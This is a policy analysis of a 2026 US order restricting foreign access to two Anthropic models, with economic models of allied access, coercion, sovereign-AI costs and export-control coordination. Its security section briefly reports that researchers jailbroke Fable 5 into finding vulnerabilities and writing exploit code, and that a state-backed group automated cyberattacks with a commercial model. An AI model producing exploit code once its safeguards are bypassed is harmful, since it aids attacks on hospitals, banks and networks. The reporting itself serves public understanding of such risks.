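On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter said Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick gave no reason. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own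 employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). One legal analysis on Mondaq says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, a 2018 statute, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS send a company an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, finds no precedent for using a rule about countries such as China and Russia to require a licence for every foreign person.

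Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in the statute. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, even though an American criminal can exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign one. The choice of law may explain this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader rules on AI safety, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private orders to individual companies. Its export powers are aimed at foreigners, so the department responded to a faulty product by restricting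 access according to nationality.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported.

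The order was in force when G7 leaders met at Evian in France. The New York Post reported that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026) quotes an American official calling the idea "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which another unnamed source gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to Карпова's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable*. The evidence for a refusal therefore comes from anonymous sources, and Britain may never have made a formal request. Three diplomats told Reuters that the leaders did discuss access for selected "trusted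 partners", according to Rose, Rinke and Payne's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

### A model of allied access

Suppose an ally's access to a model is worth v to the supplier, in revenue and goodwill, and a to the ally. With probability p, access leads to a leak that causes the supplier a loss of L. The supplier restricts access if its expected loss, pL, is greater than v, but the two countries together gain from access as long as v + a is greater than pL.

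Let v be 2, a be 6, p be 0.1 and L be 50. The supplier refuses access because its expected loss from a leak is 5, which is 3 more than its benefit of 2. The ally misses out on a benefit of 6, and the two together lose a net gain of 3. The next table changes only the chance of a leak.

| Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Supplier's gain from access | Joint gain from access | Supplier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
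| 2% | 1 | 1 | 7 | gives access |
| 10% | 5 | −3 | 3 | refuses |
| 20% | 10 | −8 | −2 | refuses |

With these values, the supplier gives access without persuasion if the chance of a leak is below 4 per cent. Above 16 per cent, refusal is better for the two countries taken together. The supplier turns down access that would produce a joint gain only when the chance is between those figures.

Even then, refusal is a coordination failure only if the ally can compensate the supplier. At a 10 per cent risk, any payment between 3 and 6 would leave both better off. If no payment is feasible, the supplier prefers to refuse, and the two governments' interests conflict.

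A leak may also harm the ally, because someone who stole access to Mythos could attack British hospitals as well as American ones. If the ally lost 30 from a leak, on top of the supplier's 50, the joint gain at a 10 per cent risk would fall from 3 to zero. An ally that complains about a restriction may therefore be overlooking that the restriction protects it too.

A supplier's choice also depends on whether it can shut out foreigners without shutting out its own citizens. Suppose use at home is worth 10 to the supplier and carries no risk of a leak, while the ally's use is worth 2 and carries an expected loss of 5. If the supplier can restrict the ally only by switching the model off for everyone, it would give up 12 to avoid that loss of 5, so it leaves the model on. If it can check nationality, it gives up only 2, so it refuses the ally.

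Anthropic's inability to separate its users should therefore have protected foreigners if American officials foresaw the worldwide shutdown, but nothing in the letter shows that they did. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the same Mondaq account that gives the 90-minute deadline. If the company can now sort its users by nationality, a future order could cut off allies with much less harm to the United States.

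### The government's security case

Anthropic's own claims support much of the case for acting. It says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Since Fable 5 is built on the same model, only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Anthropic also says that probably no model can resist all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

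Foreign intelligence services had an obvious use for such a tool. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this account. Critics of the directive accept that the danger was real. Mayer Brown says the public record gives the finding of risk a factual basis. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue against export controls on models but grant that a model with failed safeguards could help a hostile actor attack fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

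The government also had to decide before it knew how serious the flaw was. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Other companies had also raised concerns, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Suppose leaving a serious flaw open for two weeks would do the United States 50 times as much harm as a two-week shutdown. The shutdown is then worthwhile if the chance that the flaw is serious exceeds 2 per cent. Officials who acted on a 5 per cent chance would have been right, even if the flaw later proved harmless.

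That calculation assumes that a milder step, such as asking Anthropic to pause or repair the model, would not have worked. The administration says the company failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The members of Congress asked whether the department had first requested a voluntary fix, which is unclear from the two accounts.

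After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, this jailbreak gave an adversary almost nothing new. In the model, L should count only the extra damage that access makes possible, so L was close to zero for this jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that finding, and other jailbreaks could still be harmful. But the company also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre judged its safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

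The shutdown also took a tool away from people who defend networks. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. They argued that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, Cybersecitalia's *G7* reported. An unrepaired flaw in an allied bank or telephone network can also harm the United States, so denying allies access may raise some of the risks a restriction is meant to lower.

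The security case can explain why the government refused to exempt allies. If Fable 5 had a fault, exempting Britain would not have fixed it, and a Chinese agent could have used a British company's account. Cybersecitalia reported that an American official said the government was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users everywhere. Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Fable 5 then returned to all its markets at the same time.

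This reasoning applies less well to Mythos 5. Only a short list of vetted organisations used it, so the government could judge each one separately, and on 26 June it did. An exemption for a British security agency would have carried far less risk than one for the British public.

### Leverage and advantage

Some Europeans saw the directive as a way to put pressure on allies. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that it was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States would use AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. But no report has described an American demand on an ally in return for Fable or Mythos. A supplier that wants a concession has to say what it wants, and Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction in his first letter. The episode still showed every dependent state that Washington could threaten to restrict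 access, which may help the United States bargain later.

Anthropic made concessions to the government, promising earlier pre-release access to its most capable models, staff to work with government evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research. It had also been fighting with the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out.

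Allied users may have lost access mainly because they were caught in a dispute between the American government and an American company. The government's treatment of OpenAI weakens that theory a little. It asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, though it did not impose export controls.

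A government might also want to keep the best models for its own firms and agencies. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the model, this motive subtracts r times the ally's gain from the supplier's gain, where r is the weight on relative gains. If the risk of a leak is only 2 per cent, the expected loss is 1, and the supplier would give access without this motive. With it, the supplier refuses if r is more than one sixth. The ally gains six times as much as the supplier does after subtracting the expected loss, so even mild concern about being overtaken is enough to make the supplier refuse.

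Fable 5 became available again worldwide after 18 days, which suggests that the government's main motive for restricting it was not to give Americans an advantage. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first, which fits that motive better, but the government may also have found American power companies easier to vet than foreign ones.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

The European Union was seeking access to Mythos before the directive. By 1 June, Anthropic was set to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure. They were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to a Financial Times report cited in Heise's *Anthropic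 opens Mythos*.

Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. The American restrictions had complicated the talks, and the position of foreign institutions remained unclear after the controls ended. The terms were already in dispute at the start of June, so the directive probably explains only part of the delay.

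Britain's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to Bloomberg's source. The institute had tested the original Mythos and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so it seems unlikely to be an unusual security risk. Its exclusion would be evidence for the advantage motive if the American government made the decision. But Bloomberg doesn't say whether it did, and Anthropic may have had its own reasons.

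The EU had some leverage over Anthropic. In the spring, a European Commission spokesman said the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA got access a month later. The timing is consistent with the threat having worked, though talks had been under way for months. EU law lets the AI Office demand access to evaluate a model, which is a narrower right than using the model to repair European hospitals' software. If the US bans an export that the EU demands, the developer has to break one government's law or leave that government's market.

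### Why an ally cannot simply buy access

In the original example, the ally could pay the supplier 4.5, and each would be 1.5 better off than without a deal. But if the ally pays in advance, the supplier can keep the money and withdraw access, which saves it the net cost of 3. An ally that expects this won't pay. If the ally pays only afterwards, the supplier has to trust it to pay. The two governments can reduce the problem with small monthly payments, so that neither risks much at a time.

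Monthly payments do not protect what the ally spends on preparation. Suppose it must first spend 2 to rebuild its tax office and hospitals around the model. At a total price of 3.5, both sides would gain 0.5. But once the ally has spent the 2, the supplier can raise the price to just under 6, because the ally would still rather pay than lose the model. The ally ends up almost 2 worse off than if it had never begun. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A supplier government might demand support for a tariff or for tougher controls on China instead of more money.

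The supplier may promise access in good faith and then discover a jailbreak that raises its estimate of p. Even if the ally pays only while access lasts, it should not begin if it thinks the chance of losing the model before getting any benefit is more than one in five.

The letter of 26 June gave approved users little assurance of continued access. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". A company can't promise more reliable access than its government allows. Microsoft has told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services, but a lawsuit would take much longer than 90 minutes to resolve.

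Reputation can partly replace a binding promise. If a supplier would lose future sales worth 4 by cutting off an ally, its total loss from restriction is 6. That is more than the expected loss of 5 from keeping access open, so it keeps access open. There were signs of such a loss of sales in June. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said the restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers, according to Fortune (2026). The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of borders.

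Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the release shows that a competitor saw a chance to advertise, but is little evidence of how many customers left. Concern for reputation also restrains a supplier less when the supplier fears a catastrophe. If L is 100, the expected loss is 10, and the supplier restricts access despite the lost sales.

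### The AI Diffusion Rule and Pax Silica

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, divided countries into three tiers, with American allies in both the top and middle ones. Eighteen close partners in the top tier, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained in the bottom tier. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country had a default cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. This tier included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, Portugal and Greece.

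In the model's terms, the ranking was a guess at each country's p. A ceiling is less drastic than a refusal because it leaves the ally some access while limiting how much can leak. But the ranking divided the EU's single market, where companies ship goods from Germany to Poland without customs checks. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. A country in the middle group could double its ceiling by agreeing with Washington on export controls and security. The rule therefore did offer access in exchange for concessions, and governments knew in advance what the concessions were.

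The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation, according to Just Security, and reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Thirteen months later, the same department barred every foreign country from Fable 5.

The two measures restricted different layers of access. The Diffusion Rule covered chips and closed model weights but not the use of hosted models, so a Polish company could have used Claude over the internet as freely as a German one. The June directive covered hosted use and applied regardless of a country's rank, so Germany's place in the top group would not have helped it. A published ranking is still easier to plan around than a private letter while it lasts, but the Diffusion Rule's ranking lasted only four months.

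In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the signatories. The United States needs Japanese chipmaking materials and South Korean memory chips, and its partners want a supply chain that China can't interrupt. But the declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and does not guarantee its signatories access to any American model.

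An ally whose factories the United States needs should be safer from a cut-off, because good relations with it add to v. This protects the ally only if the officials who decide on access take those relations into account. The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issued the June order, in response to a warning about hacking. Japan, South Korea and Britain lost access to Fable 5 for as long as countries that had signed no agreement. They could have threatened to withhold materials or memory chips, but withholding them would have slowed construction of the data centres their own access depends on.

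## What do dependent states do, and what does it cost?

A state that can't get a binding promise of access can still reduce the harm of being cut off by depending less on its supplier. It can, for example, subsidise a domestic rival or limit what its firms buy abroad. Economists call this anti-coercion policy. These measures cost money, and they can do more harm when many states adopt them at once. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain why in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. Their main example is the payment and banking services that American firms provide to much of the world.

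### One supplier and ten customers

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps follow their model. Suppose ten countries can all use one foreign payment system. The system becomes more useful as more countries join, so it is worth 2 to each user for every country in it, or 20 when all ten join. Each country can also run a home system, which is worth 8 if local banks use it regularly and 2 if they neglect it.

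The supplier can threaten to cut off any country that refuses its demands for money or political concessions. It can demand at most the difference between what a country gets with the service and what it would get without it. Clayton and colleagues call this difference the supplier's power. If all ten countries join and neglect their home systems, the supplier can take 18 from each and leave each with 2.

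The supplier therefore gains from making its own service better and from making the alternatives worse, and in the model it does both. It encourages every country to use its service, as a planner who cared about the whole world would, but it also discourages home systems, which the planner would subsidise.

Governments foresee these demands and set their policies first. A country that bans the foreign system and supports its own keeps 8 instead of 2, so every country does this. The supplier then gets nothing, and nobody has the service that was worth 20 to each user.

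| | Each country keeps | The supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| All join, and the supplier takes all it can | 2 | 180 |
| All stay out | 8 | 0 |
| All join, and the supplier takes half | 10 | 100 |

Clayton and colleagues show that a supplier can therefore make both itself and its customers better off by credibly promising to take only a small enough share of the value. They suggest that powerful states have supported bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly for this reason. They also think that recent American and Chinese governments have felt less bound by the old rules, and that many countries are expanding their anti-coercion policies in response.

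Even with such a promise, every country can end up leaving. Suppose the supplier takes half and three countries leave anyway, perhaps because they don't trust it. The service is now worth 14 to each of the remaining seven. Each keeps 7, less than the 8 it could get at home, so they leave too. All ten would have preferred to stay and keep 10 each, but no government counted the loss its departure caused the others.

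Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They mention the financial messaging system that Russia developed after the 2014 sanctions, and a Chinese payment system meant partly to reduce exposure to American pressure. Both were still poor substitutes for the dominant system. These two cases show that governments react to coercion as the model predicts, but not that the reaction spreads until the whole system breaks up.

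Complete fragmentation is an extreme result that arises because the supplier in the simple model takes the whole gain from trade. In the more general version, countries rely less on the supplier but may still trade with it.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

A country doesn't have to replace its supplier to become much safer. Let ω be the supplier's share of what the country buys abroad in some sector, and let σ measure how easily buyers can replace one country's product with another's. If the supplier cuts the country off, the cost of the foreign bundle is multiplied by

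(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and at 1.78 for finance, where substitutes are poor. With a share (ω) of 80 per cent, 1 / (1 − ω) is 5. The exponent for finance is about 1.28, and 5 raised to that power is 7.9.

| Supplier's share | Cost multiplied by, finance | Cost multiplied by, goods |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |

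As the share approaches 100 per cent, the multiplier grows without limit, because the few remaining suppliers have to stand in for nearly everything.

The country itself loses much less than these figures suggest, since its firms can also buy from domestic suppliers. Suppose its firms spend 5 per cent of their input budget on finance and buy half of that abroad. Under the paper's fuller formula, a cut-off would then reduce profits by about 9 per cent if the supplier's share is 50 per cent, 20 per cent if it is 80, and 35 per cent if it is 95. Profits are about a fifth of national income in this calculation, so the percentage loss to the whole economy would be about a fifth as large.

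The first steps away from a dominant supplier therefore help the most. In the same example, reducing its share from 95 to 85 per cent lowers the loss of profits from 35 to 23 per cent, while reducing it from 60 to 50 per cent lowers the loss only from 11 to 9 per cent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could gain a lot of security from modest diversification if they concentrate on the few inputs that one supplier almost entirely controls. The United States and its allies often provide over 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services a country imports, so a small alternative would help most in finance.

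The new supplier gains less power than the old one loses. If a rival provides a tenth of a country's imported finance and then withdraws it, the cost of the bundle rises by only about 14 per cent. A government could therefore use a second supplier it doesn't fully trust without depending on it heavily.

### Is AI like finance?

The paper doesn't cover AI, and its estimates mainly use trade data from 2019. Its closest parallel to AI is economies of scale. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a small country's own model is expensive per user. Economies of scale also justify government action in the theory. Clayton and colleagues find that without them or any effect on prices, the best anti-coercion policy is to do nothing, because a government could not improve its firms' alternatives by steering the firms.

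But AI users depend on one another less than the users of a payment system, which is useless to a bank unless other banks join. A hospital can use a model that nobody else uses. Other customers still matter, because their fees pay for the next model and programmers write more tools for popular products. One country's departure would probably harm the remaining users less than it would in finance, so a doom loop seems less likely.

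Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI either, and it probably varies by task. A company that uses a model to summarise documents could switch to another fairly easily. A security agency that uses the best available model to find software flaws might have no good replacement. The 47-fold rise in the table could be far too high for the company and about right for the agency.

The paper also has only one coercive supplier, while AI has two producer states. Competition between them could give dependent states better terms, but could also lead each producer to demand that its customers avoid the other, as the United States has partly done with the United Arab Emirates.

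A more important difference is the motive for the restriction. In the model, the supplier threatens a cut-off to extract something, and a promise to extract less solves the problem. The June 2026 cut-off came with no known demand on allies, so such a promise would not have prevented it. A fallback helps whatever the supplier's motive.

The paper estimates losses after firms have had time to adjust. A bank that loses its AI system overnight would suffer most in the first days, before it found a replacement. The formula may therefore understate what preparation is worth.

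### What the options cost

Woodward and Rogoyski compare ways a dependent state could protect itself. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and several of the training figures are based on consultancies' web pages.

| Option | Rough cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Mainly diplomatic | The supplier breaks its promise |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Replacement chips become unavailable |
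| Adapting an open model to a national language | Under $10 million per model | Later open models are withheld |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Skilled people leave |
| Training a frontier model | $1–3 billion for one model in late 2027 | The next model costs far more |

A guarantee is the cheapest option and the only one that keeps the best models available. It corresponds to the supplier's promise in the theory, so its value depends on how much the supplier would lose by breaking it.

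A dependent state can run a licensed or open-weight model on domestic computers for government and essential services. A hospital or ministry could then keep working after a cut-off, although the model would not be a substitute for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive security work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the strongest model. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly test whether they can switch to it.

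Training a frontier model is far harder, mainly because the cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a state that paid $1 billion for a run in 2027 would need about $12 billion to keep a comparable position at the frontier in 2029. It would also need the computers. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

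A state can spend much less if it accepts being behind and settles for what Woodward and Rogoyski call "a floor, not parity". Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years the same level of ability takes an eighth as much. The drawback is greatest in security, where an attacker may be using a newer model than the defender.

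Several states can also share the cost. Ten countries splitting the cost of a $3 billion model equally would each pay $300 million. But they would have to agree where to put the computers and who could use them in a crisis, when every member might want them at once. The EU's InvestAI programme, the largest attempt at pooling, aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

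### Borrowing someone else's model

Open-weight models offer dependent states a cheaper alternative, because another country's developer has already paid for the training. Downloading one leaves a country better off if a supplier cuts it off, so the supplier can demand less of it. Downloading a Chinese model also gives China little new power over the country, because China can't take the copy back.

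But Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3, and serving a whole government would take many more. Many users will therefore rely on a cloud company to run the model, and that company can also cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run the model.

The hedge also becomes less useful over time. A stored model stays the same while attackers' tools and closed models improve, so the state needs new releases. China's proposed limits on exporting weights could interrupt those releases, and so could US restrictions. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, the Little Tech Association argued against restricting publication in a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence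 of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite to American officials that week.

All of them had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and developers of closed models lose customers to open ones. The dispute still matters to dependent states because American restrictions could reach the cloud companies through which many foreigners use Chinese models. A state that had stored its own copy of the models would be less exposed.

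Anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a release that helps a ministry defend its network also helps people trying to break into it. But a state gains no security by refusing to download the model, since attackers will have it anyway.

### What governments have chosen

Britain has mostly bought the cheaper forms of protection. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI firms. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials don't claim this will put the country at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic, because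 it can't buy continued access to American models by itself.

The Gulf states have spent far more, mainly to get closer to the United States. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models, Falcon, and an agreement with the United States on a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Saudi Arabia plans to spend over $100 billion through a state company, HUMAIN, on similar terms. Much of this spending gives the Gulf states better access, so they would lose more if the United States ended that access.

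India has concentrated on using AI at home. Its government supports Sarvam, a company that builds Indian-language models for uses such as health and education. India also has a new supercomputer, but it depends on Emirati money and American chips. Japan is paying for selected domestic models and computing power as a fallback while still buying from abroad. South Korea has pursued domestic models more directly. In 2025 its government chose five Korean teams to compete to build national models.

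These programmes have not ended dependence on American technology. Countries that build their own data centres to avoid American cloud companies usually still fill them with American chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose index Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually American. It also found that all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States or China.

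### The argument in Europe

European governments began discussing alternatives soon after the June cut-off. By the end of that month, Austria was urging the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Moving only the company's servers would probably have changed little, because American export rules can apply to American technology abroad. The US government could try to prevent the much larger step of moving the company itself.

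Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, later argued in Le Monde that Europe must build its own frontier models. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports his reply to people who want Europe to concentrate on applications and let others pay for the models. They compare AI to the internet, where much of the money went to companies that built services on it. Mensch answers that nobody owned the internet's protocols, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access. He expects Europe to receive only second-tier export versions if it doesn't build its own models.

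Mensch's opponents can fairly reply that open models made elsewhere are already adequate for many ordinary uses. His argument is stronger for uses that need the best model, such as cyber defence, but it depends on Europe being able to build such a model, which is doubtful given the cost figures. Mistral would also receive much of the money he wants Europe to spend.

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together the heads of large technology and industrial companies in Paris, including Siemens, Airbus and the chipmaking-equipment firm ASML. Mistral and ASML agreed to expand Europe's computing capacity for advanced models and plan to set up chip development centres with BMW, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Macron said the partners had not yet settled budgets or timetables. Mistral, valued at €21 billion, expects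 revenue of at least €1 billion in 2026, which would not be enough to pay for a one-gigawatt data centre.

The EU's upper estimate for the total cost of sovereign AI is €18 billion, but a study commissioned by CCIA Europe puts it at €115 billion over ten years, as ITPro reports. CCIA Europe is a trade body whose members are mainly American companies that would lose sales if Europe bought from its own suppliers. They have reason to make the project look expensive, while officials who favour it have the opposite incentive.

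The higher figure of €115 billion isn't absurd. Over ten years it comes to €11.5 billion a year, or about €26 for each person in the EU, and the whole sum would pay for only about three one-gigawatt data centres. That would be a lot to spend on a reserve system that keeps public services running, but it is probably too little to match the American developers for ten years. Until governments say which of these two goals they want, nobody can tell from the estimates whether sovereignty is affordable.

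### Waste, insurance or competition?

Spare capacity can be worth having even if it is never used. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $2 billion, and a fallback costing $100 million a year would halve the damage. The fallback pays for itself if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent a year. It may be worthwhile at a lower chance, because a supplier can demand less from a country that has an alternative. It also protects against a developer's bankruptcy, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider a real danger given how much the leading companies depend on investors' confidence.

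The extra capacity protects a country only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original supply. A domestic data centre with American chips would keep running if the country lost access to hosted models, but it couldn't replace broken chips or expand if Washington also blocked chip sales. Using two American cloud providers gives even less protection, since one US order can apply to both.

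A state can also spend too much on protection. In the finance example, most of the benefit came from first moving away from near-total dependence, so a country that already has several good suppliers gains little from adding another. The money may also be better spent elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski think that, for a country with limited resources, a pound spent on basic security, such as installing updates and controlling passwords, almost certainly gives more protection today than a pound spent on training models.

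Satellite navigation shows that costly duplication can also be useful. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. A credible American promise of continued, accurate service might have made some of that spending unnecessary. But most phones now combine several of these systems and find their position more reliably than with GPS alone, so the spending brought a benefit even though the United States never cut off its allies.

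Sharing could lead governments to spend too little on AI systems rather than too much. In Clayton and colleagues' theory, governments overspend because only domestic firms can use a country's home system, so each government duplicates what the others build. But every country can use an open-weight model, so each government would rather wait for another to pay for it. If Britain's national model turns out well, for instance, Portugal could download it for free, and British taxpayers would have paid for part of Portugal's protection.

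## Can governments restrict too little?

The United States and China might both be safer if neither released an open model that could guide a small criminal gang through shutting down a hospital network. But each could gain money and influence by releasing one, and one country's release can undo the restraint of all the others. Governments may therefore restrict too little, even if they would all prefer that nobody released such a model.

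### Two suppliers

Suppose two states can each sell such a capability or withhold it. If both withhold, each avoids harm worth 6 and gives up sales worth 2, so each is 4 better off than if both sold. A state that withholds alone loses the sales and still suffers the harm, so it gets −2. The state that sells alone takes some of the other's customers and gets g. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B withholds | B sells |
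|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 4, 4 | −2, g |
| A sells | g, −2 | 0, 0 |

If g is 3, this is an assurance game. A state that expects the other to withhold gets 4 by withholding and 3 by selling, so it withholds. If it expects the other to sell, it sells too. It should withhold only if it thinks the chance that the other will withhold is above two in three. If g is 5, selling is better whatever the other state does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for selling alone would turn it back into an assurance game.

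More suppliers make restraint harder. With five suppliers and g at 3, each will withhold only if it sees at least a two-in-three chance that all four others will too. If the others decide independently, it must be about 90 per cent confident in each one. In *Export Controls, Market Structure and International Coordination*, García-Alonso and Hartley (1999) studied exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They found that the need to coordinate depends on how governments perceive their security and how their firms compete.

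If the two suppliers face the same choice every year, restraint can last even when g is 5. A state that sells gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a state that withholds gets 4 every year, so it withholds if it values next year at least a fifth as much as this one. If it could sell in secret for five years, it would withhold only if it valued next year at least 72 per cent as much as this one. With model weights, a single release ends the benefit of withholding that model without anyone deciding to retaliate, and so does a single theft.

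### How CoCom held together and where it leaked

Western governments faced this problem during the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17, included Japan and most of NATO. No treaty bound them, but they met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods and kept the committee going until 1994 (Lind and Mastanduno, *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025).

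CoCom's members were military allies with a common enemy, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most a tenth of their total trade. In the game's terms, the avoided harm was large and g was small. The committee worked best in the 1960s, when members had settled on a short list of goods with clear military uses.

CoCom, the Western bloc's export control body, let sensitive goods through partly because its rules allowed members to ask for exceptions. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. The US government let one company sell precision grinding machines that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the US asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

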